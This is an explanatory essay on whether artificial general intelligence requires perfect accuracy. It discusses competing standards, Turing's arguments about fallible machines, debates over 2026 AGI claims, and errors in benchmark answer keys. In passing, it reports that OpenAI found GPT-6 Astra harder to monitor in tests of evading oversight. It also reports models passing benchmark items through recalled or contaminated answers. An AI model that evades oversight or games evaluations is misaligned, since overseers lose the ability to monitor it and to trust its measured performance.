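# Whether artificial general intelligence requires perfect accuracy, and how human performance sets the standard

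## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with broad, human-level cognitive ability, though definitions differ on how broad that ability must be and which humans it is compared with. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested to reporters that AGI may have arrived with the model. Brockman also posted that Astra had "saturated" a test called ARC-AGI-3, according to the news outlet Information Age. ARC Prize, which makes the test, confirmed a near-perfect score but wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

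The two sides agreed on the score but differed over what a score has to show, and the announcements did little to clarify that. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived, but the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither he nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing, according to a news report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Nobody can say whether a system has passed until someone sets the pass mark and decides whether it is perfection.

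### Three standards

People who argue about AGI use at least three different pass marks, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

One standard is the *no-error standard*, under which a generally intelligent system does not get things wrong, so a single clear blunder is enough to disqualify it. Hardly anyone states this as a definition. It appears mostly in reactions to mistakes, when someone posts a chatbot's failure at a simple riddle and treats the question as settled.

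A system meets the *every-task standard* if it can succeed at every kind of task that a person can do, so failing at a single kind is enough to rule it out. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, seems to have had a similar standard in mind when he told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". ARC Prize applies the standard to learning instead of performance, defining an AGI as a system that can learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they can.

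The *comparison standard* compares a system's results on a list of abilities with those of a chosen group of people (the reference population). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a version that covers ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. A system could make mistakes and still score above the median on all ten faculties, because the people in the sample make mistakes too.

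Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that generally intelligent artificial systems already exist "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous reproduces the passage in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Whether the claim is right depends heavily on which standard counts as reasonable, because the three standards lead to different verdicts even on familiar cases.

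How well a system performs is separate from how many kinds of task it can perform. A pocket calculator reliably gives the right answer to any sum that fits its display. If freedom from error were enough for general intelligence, the calculator would be a strong candidate. But it fails the every-task standard, and on a list of human abilities it would score at the top for arithmetic and at the bottom for nearly everything else. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) uses the same example to separate the two dimensions. It describes calculators as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) as general but barely articulate.

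A defender of the no-error standard will reply that it applies to the whole range of human tasks, not just arithmetic. That solves the calculator problem, but it turns the standard into a much stricter version of the every-task standard, with no errors allowed, and it is unclear whether any person would meet it.

A typical adult would fail the no-error standard, because typical adults misadd restaurant bills and forget names. They would also fail the every-task standard if "a person" is read literally to mean any person at all, since most adults cannot land an airliner, read a chest X-ray or speak Hungarian. The standard becomes much easier if "a person" means "nearly any person". A typical adult passes the comparison standard almost by definition, because typical adults are the yardstick. But people's abilities are uneven, so someone near the middle overall may well fall below the standard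 on one ability or another.

Radiologists read X-rays far better than the public does but still miss some tumors, so they fail the no-error standard even in their own field. They fail the every-task standard for the same reason everyone else does. Whether they meet the comparison standard depends on the comparison group. A radiologist probably does well against the general public on a broad list of abilities, but may be average among other radiologists at reading scans and hopeless among structural engineers at designing bridges. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, raised this difficulty with Information Age by asking "Which humans?" about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans."

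So the calculator meets only the no-error standard, and the two people meet only the standard of comparison with other people. None of them meets the every-task standard, read literally. A system that did every job people do, but made mistakes about as often as competent workers in each job, would meet the every-task standard and still fail the no-error standard.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes one example, ARC-AGI-3, which has 135 abstract puzzle environments. *Accuracy* is the share of a test's items that a system answers correctly, so 39 right answers out of 40 is an accuracy of 97.5 percent. Some leaderboard percentages are not accuracies. The ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, also reflects how many actions the player needed, so a score of 99.9 percent does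 not mean that the model solved 999 of every 1,000 puzzles.

*Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same task or a slightly altered one. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. Suppose both average 90 percent on a test of 100 questions. The first always answers the same 90 questions correctly, while the second has a 90 percent chance of answering any question correctly on each try. If each question is asked ten times, the first system gets 90 questions right on all ten tries, but the second does so for only about 35, because 0.9 to the tenth power is roughly 0.35. Anyone working with the two systems would soon notice the difference. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of a single task can produce "wildly different results", particularly when the task is complex and has several steps.

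A *human baseline* is the human result with which a system's score is compared. The AGI Society lists a score of 41.4 percent for Astra on the AutomationBench benchmark. That score would be superhuman if skilled people scored 30 percent, but bad if they scored 95 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, and ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer on 96 percent of levels.

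*Saturation* is the point at which systems score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it can no longer show which is better. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* applies the word to a 98 percent score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark, and to the 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The previous model scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Next Web (2026).

Such comparisons need care because the *harness*, the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools during a test, can change a score substantially. ARC Prize tested Astra at its highest reasoning setting in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 98.6 percent in a second harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The well-known 99.9 percent score also came from the second harness, at a somewhat lower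 reasoning setting. Whether Astra saturates the benchmark therefore depends on which harness one considers a fair part of the test.

Burnell and colleagues compare the puzzle to deciding that someone has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator. They would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, arguing that a score for the bare model is less and less informative about how the system performs in use. That seems right for most purposes, but it means that "Astra scored 99.9 percent" is a claim about Astra together with a particular arrangement of software.

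### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about weapons, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, and the original idea included none of this testing vocabulary. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, meant AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase" of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. The examples include managing a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. In Gubrud's view, such systems need not be conscious or have any other competence irrelevant to the job.

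Gubrud's "essentially any phase" comes fairly close to the every-task standard, at least within industry and war, but the definition contains no accuracy figure. The only mistakes mentioned in the paper are human ones. Gubrud wrote that people get tired, slack off, go home and make errors, and thought that people, rather than materials or technology, had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War.

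The term did not catch on for some years, and then other people coined it again. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" and recalls not especially liking the phrase. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book came out in 2007.

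Its definition was looser than Gubrud's. An AGI would have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, could solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and could learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created. The closest thing to a threshold is the phrase "reasonable degree". Like Gubrud's, the definition gives no figure for accuracy, and it does not require an AGI to solve every problem.

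The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers frustrated by projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They complained that Deep Blue played superb chess but could do nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, regarded the term as a pejorative because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on small problems, some of which later turned out to matter a lot.

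Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, also had doubts about the word "general". He wrote that no real-world intelligence will ever be "totally general", because every actual system has limitations and handles some kinds of problem better than others. On his view, generality comes in degrees, and no real system could meet a literal standard of handling every task.

### Intelligent, safe to rely on, worth paying for

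Much of the confusion about perfection comes from treating three questions about a system as one: whether it is generally intelligent, whether it is safe to rely on, and whether it is worth paying for. The answers can differ. A calculator is safe to rely on for sums and worth its few dollars, though nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. It would be unsafe to let a first-year medical student perform surgery alone, even though the student is generally intelligent by any sensible account.

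Demanding near-perfect accuracy often makes sense when deciding whether to rely on a system. An error rate of one in a hundred is a nuisance in a program that recommends music, but in a pharmacy that fills 10,000 prescriptions a month it means 100 wrong ones. The tolerable rate depends on the job and on the harm a mistake would do, so no single figure could suit everything a general system might do. Fried raises a concern about reliance when he cautions that it remains to be seen whether Astra can do advanced work in the real world without critical errors. If it can't, that would be a strong reason not to give Astra the work. It would bear less directly on Astra's intelligence, and how much it should count there is disputed.

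Reliance also depends on things that accuracy does not measure. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will tend to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. A model could be more accurate than its predecessor and still be riskier to leave unattended. Burnell and colleagues also hold that even a full set of ability tests is no substitute for trying a system on the workflow someone intends to use it for.

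Whether a system is worth paying for depends on its price, its speed and what else the money could buy. A program that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours to make the same fix, though both are equally correct. The ARC-AGI-3 run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts. Those figures matter to a buyer, but they don't show how intelligent the system or the participants are. A system can also be worth using whether or not it is AGI. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself and lacks a creative spark, but that it works faster and lets him get more done.

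OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require perfect accuracy, because a system can outperform people and still make errors. Nor does it require the system to do every task, because "most" leaves room for whole kinds of work that it cannot do. Johnson, in Information Age, objects to using economic value as the measure. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so a change in the labor market could make a system an AGI, or stop it from being one, even if the system itself stayed the same.

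## Whether intelligence requires freedom from error

Hardly anyone explicitly defends the view that intelligence requires freedom from error, but many people mistakenly reason as if it were true.

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. People make mistakes.
3. The standard of general intelligence that applies to people also applies to machines.
4. So a machine can make mistakes and still be generally intelligent.

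If people are generally intelligent and also make mistakes, then general intelligence does not require freedom from error. The premise that people and machines should be judged by the same standard is needed only to answer someone who thinks machines must meet a higher one. Most of the serious disagreement is about that premise.

The argument shows only that getting something wrong doesn't prove a machine isn't intelligent. It doesn't show that any machine is intelligent. It also sets no limit on how many mistakes a machine may make or how bad they may be, so it applies even to a system that gets everything wrong.

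Chen and colleagues mention the view that nothing has general intelligence, people included, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They think Turing would have done the same. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, was less sure, because Turing had an exact idea of universal computation but may never have thought of intelligence in that way. Someone who denies that people have general intelligence can keep the no-error standard, but has to drop "human-level" from the usual definition of AGI.

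Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* says one reason people make mistakes is that they are "cognitive misers", who tend to use quick, low-effort ways of thinking even when slower ones would be more accurate.

### Turing and the infallible machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the argument in 1947, a year before the first stored-program electronic computer ran. His *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), delivered in London, addresses an objection from mathematical logic that the idea of an intelligent machine contains a contradiction.

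A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, together with rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough for a machine to check every step. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if such a system can express ordinary arithmetic and proves only true statements, there is some statement it can neither prove nor disprove. His proof constructs a statement, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would have proved a false statement, so it cannot prove G. G is therefore true, which means the system cannot prove the opposite of G either. Adding G as a new axiom doesn't help much, because there is a similar statement that the enlarged system can neither prove nor disprove.

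Turing had found a related limit on machines. A machine, A, is meant to take the description of any machine and answer whether that machine will ever print "Yes". A second machine, B, contains a copy of A. B runs the copy on B's own description, then prints "Yes" if the copy answers no and prints nothing if it answers yes. Any answer A gives about B is therefore wrong, and A can avoid the error only by never giving one.

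No machine can answer every question about whether a formula has a proof without getting some wrong. Critics counted this against machines, arguing that a machine that never errs must sometimes give no answer, while a mathematician who gets stuck will look for new methods and ought to reach an answer eventually.

Turing replied with a plea for "fair play", proposing that the machine be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. He argued that mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, and people readily overlook those blunders and give them another chance, but "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems amount to almost exactly that, but they don't establish how much intelligence a machine might display if it made no pretence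 of being infallible.

Turing's famous sentence goes a bit further than the theorems do. If "infallible" means answering every question correctly, then no machine is infallible, intelligent or not. If it means never giving a wrong answer, then a machine that never answers anything is infallible. The theorems don't show that a machine must be unintelligent if it answers only when it has a proof and otherwise admits that it doesn't know. To reach that conclusion, Turing also needs the idea that intelligence involves attempting problems for which no guaranteed method exists. This idea is plausible, and it describes what the mathematician in his example does, but nobody has proved it as a theorem.

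Turing put the point more bluntly the next year in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that the argument from Gödel depends on the condition that the machine must not make mistakes, but "this is not ...". His example is a story about the mathematician Gauss as a young boy. A teacher asks for the sum 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, and Gauss at once writes down 483, having noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps and so allow a shortcut. Turing then imagines a sum in which the numbers seem to rise by 11 each time, from 23 to 199, but the ninth is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might use the shortcut again and answer 1,887 instead of 1,888. The less intelligent children, adding the numbers one by one, would be unlikely to make that mistake.

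Human memory may involve a similar trade-off. Medical Xpress (2014) reported a study by Hunt and Chittka in which people who were especially good at learning rules and classifying objects were also especially prone to false memories. Chittka suggested that false memories might be a by-product of the clever ways brains keep track of the world. The finding is only a correlation, but it fits the Gauss story, where the boy's quickness and his error have the same source.

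### Two complaints about machines and mistakes

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must work out which is which. This "imitation game", now better known as the Turing test, builds human fallibility into the standard, because the machine has to pass for a person and people make mistakes. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but it was probably deliberate, given what he later says about arithmetic.

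In response to the argument from Gödel, Turing accepts that every machine has questions it will answer wrongly or not at all, and that catching a machine out in this way gives people "a certain feeling of superiority". He replies that critics have asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. People also give wrong answers too often to justify being very pleased when a machine does. And a person who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines, since another may answer the same question correctly.

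Other critics made the opposite complaint, that machines cannot make mistakes. Making mistakes was on a list of things that machines would supposedly never do, along with falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing was tempted to retort, "Are they any the worse for that?" On a more sympathetic reading, he thought, the critics meant that an interrogator could identify the machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the imitation game would make mistakes on purpose.

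Alan Turing thought the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes came from confusing two kinds of mistake. An *error of functioning* happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. An *error of conclusion* happens when the machine's output means something false. A machine could type "0 = 1" repeatedly and be in perfect working order. Another machine might draw general conclusions from past observations, as scientists do, and any such method will occasionally lead to a false result.

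The distinction fits today's language models well. When a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle, its chips have normally done every multiplication correctly, so it has made an error of conclusion but not an error of functioning. It can therefore be true both that computers only follow their programs and that chatbots get things wrong.

Turing's passing remark about scientific method may be the best argument in the paper against the no-error standard. A calculator can be right every time because a sum has one answer and a known procedure always reaches it, but many questions that call for intelligence have to be answered on incomplete evidence. Suppose that nine in ten patients with certain symptoms have flu, the tenth has something rarer, and no available test can tell them apart. A doctor who diagnoses flu every time is doing as well as anyone could and is still wrong about one patient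 in ten. Any person or machine that answers such questions will sometimes be wrong, however intelligent, and can avoid error only by not answering.

### The argument in 2026

Chen and colleagues updated the argument in *Nature* in February 2026. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields including philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do nearly every cognitive task that people can. They also require breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

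In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson lists four things that, according to the article, general intelligence does not require. It need not be perfect, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialty. It also need not be universal, work the way human minds do, or exceed human ability. Chen told the university that there is "a common misconception that AGI must be perfect", and that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, or ability beyond the human level. This confusion probably explains why some critics, though not all, expect general intelligence to be free from error.

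The four propose three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single decisive test. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the leading language models had already reached the first two tiers. In March 2025, other researchers at the university had found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they picked the real humans.

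Under this scheme, successes add up, and one failure does not cancel them. The authors say that people assess one another this way and credit individual humans with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than already exists for language models.

They respond similarly to the objection that language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. They write that hallucination is becoming less common and would not disqualify a system anyway, because people also misremember things, reason with biases and fall for illusions, often while sounding confident. This defeats the view that any false statement disqualifies a system, but it is a weaker reply to critics who object to the rate or kind of mistakes. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, for example, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus fault models for giving confident verdicts on thin evidence.

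### The look-up table and the shifting definition

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected at Daily Nous that the definition "fails immediately". His counterexample is a machine that contains only an enormous table of every possible conversation up to a certain length, each with a sensible next reply. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply. It could handle any task that involves typing questions and reading answers, but no one would call it intelligent, and Maudlin thinks that only the people who made the table were.

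One objection to Turing's test is that a machine could pass it without thinking, by looking up its replies in a table. Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's 1950 paper traces this objection to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956, although philosophers usually credit Ned Block, who published a version in 1981. Copeland replies that no such table could exist in the actual world. If the interrogator could choose among only 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the table would need 10^60 entries for the last turn alone, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. For Copeland, the example shows that passing the test does not guarantee thought in every imaginable world. Turing never claimed that it did, because he was offering a practical criterion, not a definition.

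Maudlin knows the point about size and thinks it irrelevant. If an unintelligent system can produce the right behavior in principle, its minimum size is an open question, and Maudlin thinks language models prove that it can be smaller than the visible universe. That last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is in dispute. But the rest of his objection seems right against anyone who *defines* intelligence by performance, so it is a bigger problem for Chen and colleagues, who begin from a definition, than for Turing.

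Maudlin's table never makes a mistake, and it still isn't intelligent. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that the *Nature* definition cannot distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal would fail to distinguish it from pyrite. Feser says that when someone trips up an AI program, the failure reveals that it doesn't understand what it is "saying", but that fixing the failure would only produce "a more convincing simulation". A machine that never erred would therefore still fail Feser's standard, so the disagreement with Feser is not about error.

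Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, found "something shifty" in the definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet they see an anthropocentric bias in the objection that some human cognitive tasks involve a body. They point out that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien communicating by radio. Story answers that the alien might be intelligent but would not have *general* intelligence as they define it, because it would lack the human ability to control movement.

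They could reply that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, but Feser complains that they never explain what "cognitive" means, and until they do it is hard to say who is right. Story's objection matters here because the argument about error also uses people as the standard, in that machines are allowed mistakes because people make them. Dropping that standard whenever people can do something that machines can't would be too convenient.

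### Whether the same standard applies

Maudlin also rejects the idea that fairness requires judging people and machines by the same behavior. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If a shopper knew that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and looking harder wouldn't be biased. Maudlin thinks the same is true of computers. People infer that someone is intelligent partly from knowing that the person has a human brain and isn't cheating with a phone, and they lack that background knowledge about a machine.

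Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, calls the symmetry between people and language models "fictitious". Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behavior, so there is no competing explanation to intelligence. But engineers do know that a language model operates by statistically predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and Vannacci holds that this explains its behavior without appealing to understanding.

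This argument seems to count against human intelligence too. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the firing of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Knowing the general principle also falls far short of knowing how a system solves a given problem. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Erika Johnson's university that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci could answer that people are the original examples of intelligence and so count as intelligent whatever neuroscience discovers. But then treating people differently from other systems would depend on where the word "intelligence" came from, which is a weak reason for denying the word to anything else.

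Both objections are about how much evidence a system's behavior provides that it is intelligent. The argument about error requires only that the same standard of intelligence apply to people and machines. A museum may ask for more paperwork from a dealer with a history of selling forgeries, but that doesn't change what makes a painting a Vermeer. Similarly, someone can want more evidence before calling a machine intelligent and still agree that intelligence doesn't require perfection in people or machines.

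In the critics' favor, though, people may learn more about a machine from a strange mistake than they would about a person, if they know less about what lies behind the machine's good answers. A colleague who miscounts the letters in a word is probably tired, but nobody has such an easy explanation when a machine does it, so it is reasonable to wonder what else the machine can't do.

### Marcus's calculator

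Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects to mistakes as such. In 2023 he responded to Shane Legg, who had defined AGI as "better than typical human performance" on nearly every cognitive task an ordinary person can do. Legg had added that some people now set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it. Marcus thought Legg was the one moving the bar, and compared the change to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

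Marcus argues that although people are terrible at multidigit arithmetic, nobody would buy a calculator just because it beat the average person, or even the best person, at sums. It has to be right every time, because "that's what it's there for". By the same reasoning, a car should go forward when the driver presses the accelerator, and a chatbot should write a biography without making things up. Marcus wants machines to do what people ask of them, and considers it a huge downgrade to aim for beating "most (untrained) humans most of the time".

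Accuracy matters in tools, but it affects whether a machine is safe to rely on, not whether it is intelligent. A car with a dependable accelerator is no more intelligent than one whose accelerator sticks. An accountant who adds by hand and makes one mistake in a thousand sums is less accurate than a calculator, but only the accountant is intelligent.

Chen and colleagues similarly complain that industry leaders base their standards on profitability and so demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody expects of an individual person.

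Marcus makes a better point in the same passage, that an AGI should decline the tasks it can't do "and have the wisdom to know the difference". Knowing the limits of one's competence is a cognitive ability, and a system without it lacks something that most adults have to some degree. But this ability doesn't require perfect accuracy. A weather forecaster who predicts rain with 70 percent confidence, and is right on 70 percent of those occasions, knows those limits very well even though the forecast is wrong three times in ten.

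Someone who has a calculator but insists on doing long multiplication mentally, and gets it wrong, shows poor judgment. The same criticism applies to a system that could use a calculator and doesn't. Mistakes can therefore count against a system's intelligence when they show that it lacks an ability, even if intelligence doesn't require perfect accuracy.

Marcus doesn't really hold the no-error standard. About 18 months earlier, he had proposed a definition that requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", which is well short of perfection. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive. Ordinary untrained people could meet three of the bet's criteria but not the other two. On Marcus's definition, he and Legg disagree about which people a machine has to match and how dependably, not about the calculator.

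He could still reply that people are building AGI for a purpose, so what they want from it belongs in the definition. Some definitions, including OpenAI's, do work that way. But then a system as intelligent as any person could fail to be an AGI because it wasn't dependable enough to sell. It would be clearer to say that the system isn't ready for use.

### How harshly people judge machines

Turing guessed in 1947 that people would show machines no mercy, and psychologists have since tested something close to this. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) reports five experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. The forecasting tasks included predicting how well MBA students would do, using their application data, and ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and learned how accurate they were. Others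 saw a human's forecasts, both, or neither. All participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's future forecasts or to the human's.

The model was the better choice because its forecasts were more accurate than the human ones. Yet people who had seen the model perform, even those who had watched it beat the human, were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

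This isn't a general dislike of algorithms, since Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Most of those participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, which may explain the difference. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in a 2018 follow-up that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

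In all these studies, people were deciding what to rely on, not judging whether the algorithm was intelligent, so the results don't show that people hold machines to a higher standard of intelligence. They do give a reason to distrust the feeling that a machine's blunder proves it isn't intelligent, since people rejected the model even after watching it outperform a human, and lost money as a result.

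Asking more of a machine than of a person isn't always a bias. Someone might reasonably want a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver, because a software fault in one car may be present in every car of the same model. A careful, sober driver also gains little from a car that is only as safe as the average human driver, because that average includes drunk and reckless drivers. A few very bad drivers can lower the average so much that most people drive better than it. Those people can reasonably want a car that is safer than average by some margin, without demanding that it never crash.

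## What a score of 100 percent on a test shows

A system can score 100 percent on a hard test despite making several mistakes, or score below 100 despite making none, so the score is not a reliable way to find a system that never errs.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on five of them. A solver who answers every question correctly will score 95 percent, because five of the correct answers will be marked wrong. To score 100 percent, a solver must give the same five wrong answers as the key. Even a solver who scores 97 percent must have given at least two of those wrong answers.

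A score of 95 is harder to interpret. The system may have answered every question correctly, or it may have matched all five of the key's mistakes and got five other questions wrong, which would make its true accuracy 90 percent.

As many as 5 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, contain errors, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*. The errors lowered some models' scores more than others. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on the original test and second from the top on a corrected version.

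A system that matches an error in a test's answer key may have made the same mistake as the question writer, guessed, or been trained on the test's answers, which researchers call contamination. Land and Bikel (2026) used the responses of 114 models to look for errors in the answer keys of multiple-choice benchmarks. One leading reward model (a model that grades other models' answers) agreed with the incorrect keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. Contamination would explain the difference, but so would tuning the model too closely to the benchmark.

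### What audits have found

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers hand-checked the answers to a subset of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They labeled the errors by type and traced questions to their original sources where they could. They found enough errors to justify a corrected subset, but the rest was hard to fix automatically.

Newer tests are much harder, and their answer keys seem to have more errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, most of them from professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Only questions that leading AI models got wrong went on to human review. This filter makes the exam harder, but it probably also favors questions with wrong keys, since a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if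 that would take more than five minutes.

The exam's organizers later had experts check two samples of 300 questions and let the question writers reply. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public set and about 18 percent of a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The rate for that subset rose to 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. These figures only approximate error rates, because a dissenting expert may be wrong. In several cases one reviewer knew of something crucial, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

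Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They judged 668 questions sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores. Models gained 7 to 10 points on the revised exam as a whole, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the text-only exam. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 14 percent to 52 percent on them, so many of its apparent failures were due to errors in the exam.

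One of the corrected questions was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The answer key gave a rate below 100 percent because of tiny numerical differences in how the hardware does the calculations. In theory the rate is exactly 100 percent, so a model that correctly worked out the answer from the theory would have lost the mark.

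Mathematics tests also contain errors. The research group Epoch AI, which makes FrontierMath, had a random sample of the test's problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. But in June 2026 it released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals. Although some of the errors may not have changed the final answer, the eightfold difference suggests that expert reviewers miss many errors when a problem can take a researcher hours or days to solve.

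Coding tests use automatic checks as their answer key. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real bugs from open-source software and runs hidden tests on its fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited problems have no flaws. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name.

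GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. It passed because it had prior information about the answer.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. The best models had already scored 80.3 percent, which is more than the roughly 70 percent of tasks that work properly, so they must have passed some broken ones. They may have passed some of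 these without guesswork or memory, because some of the broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes.

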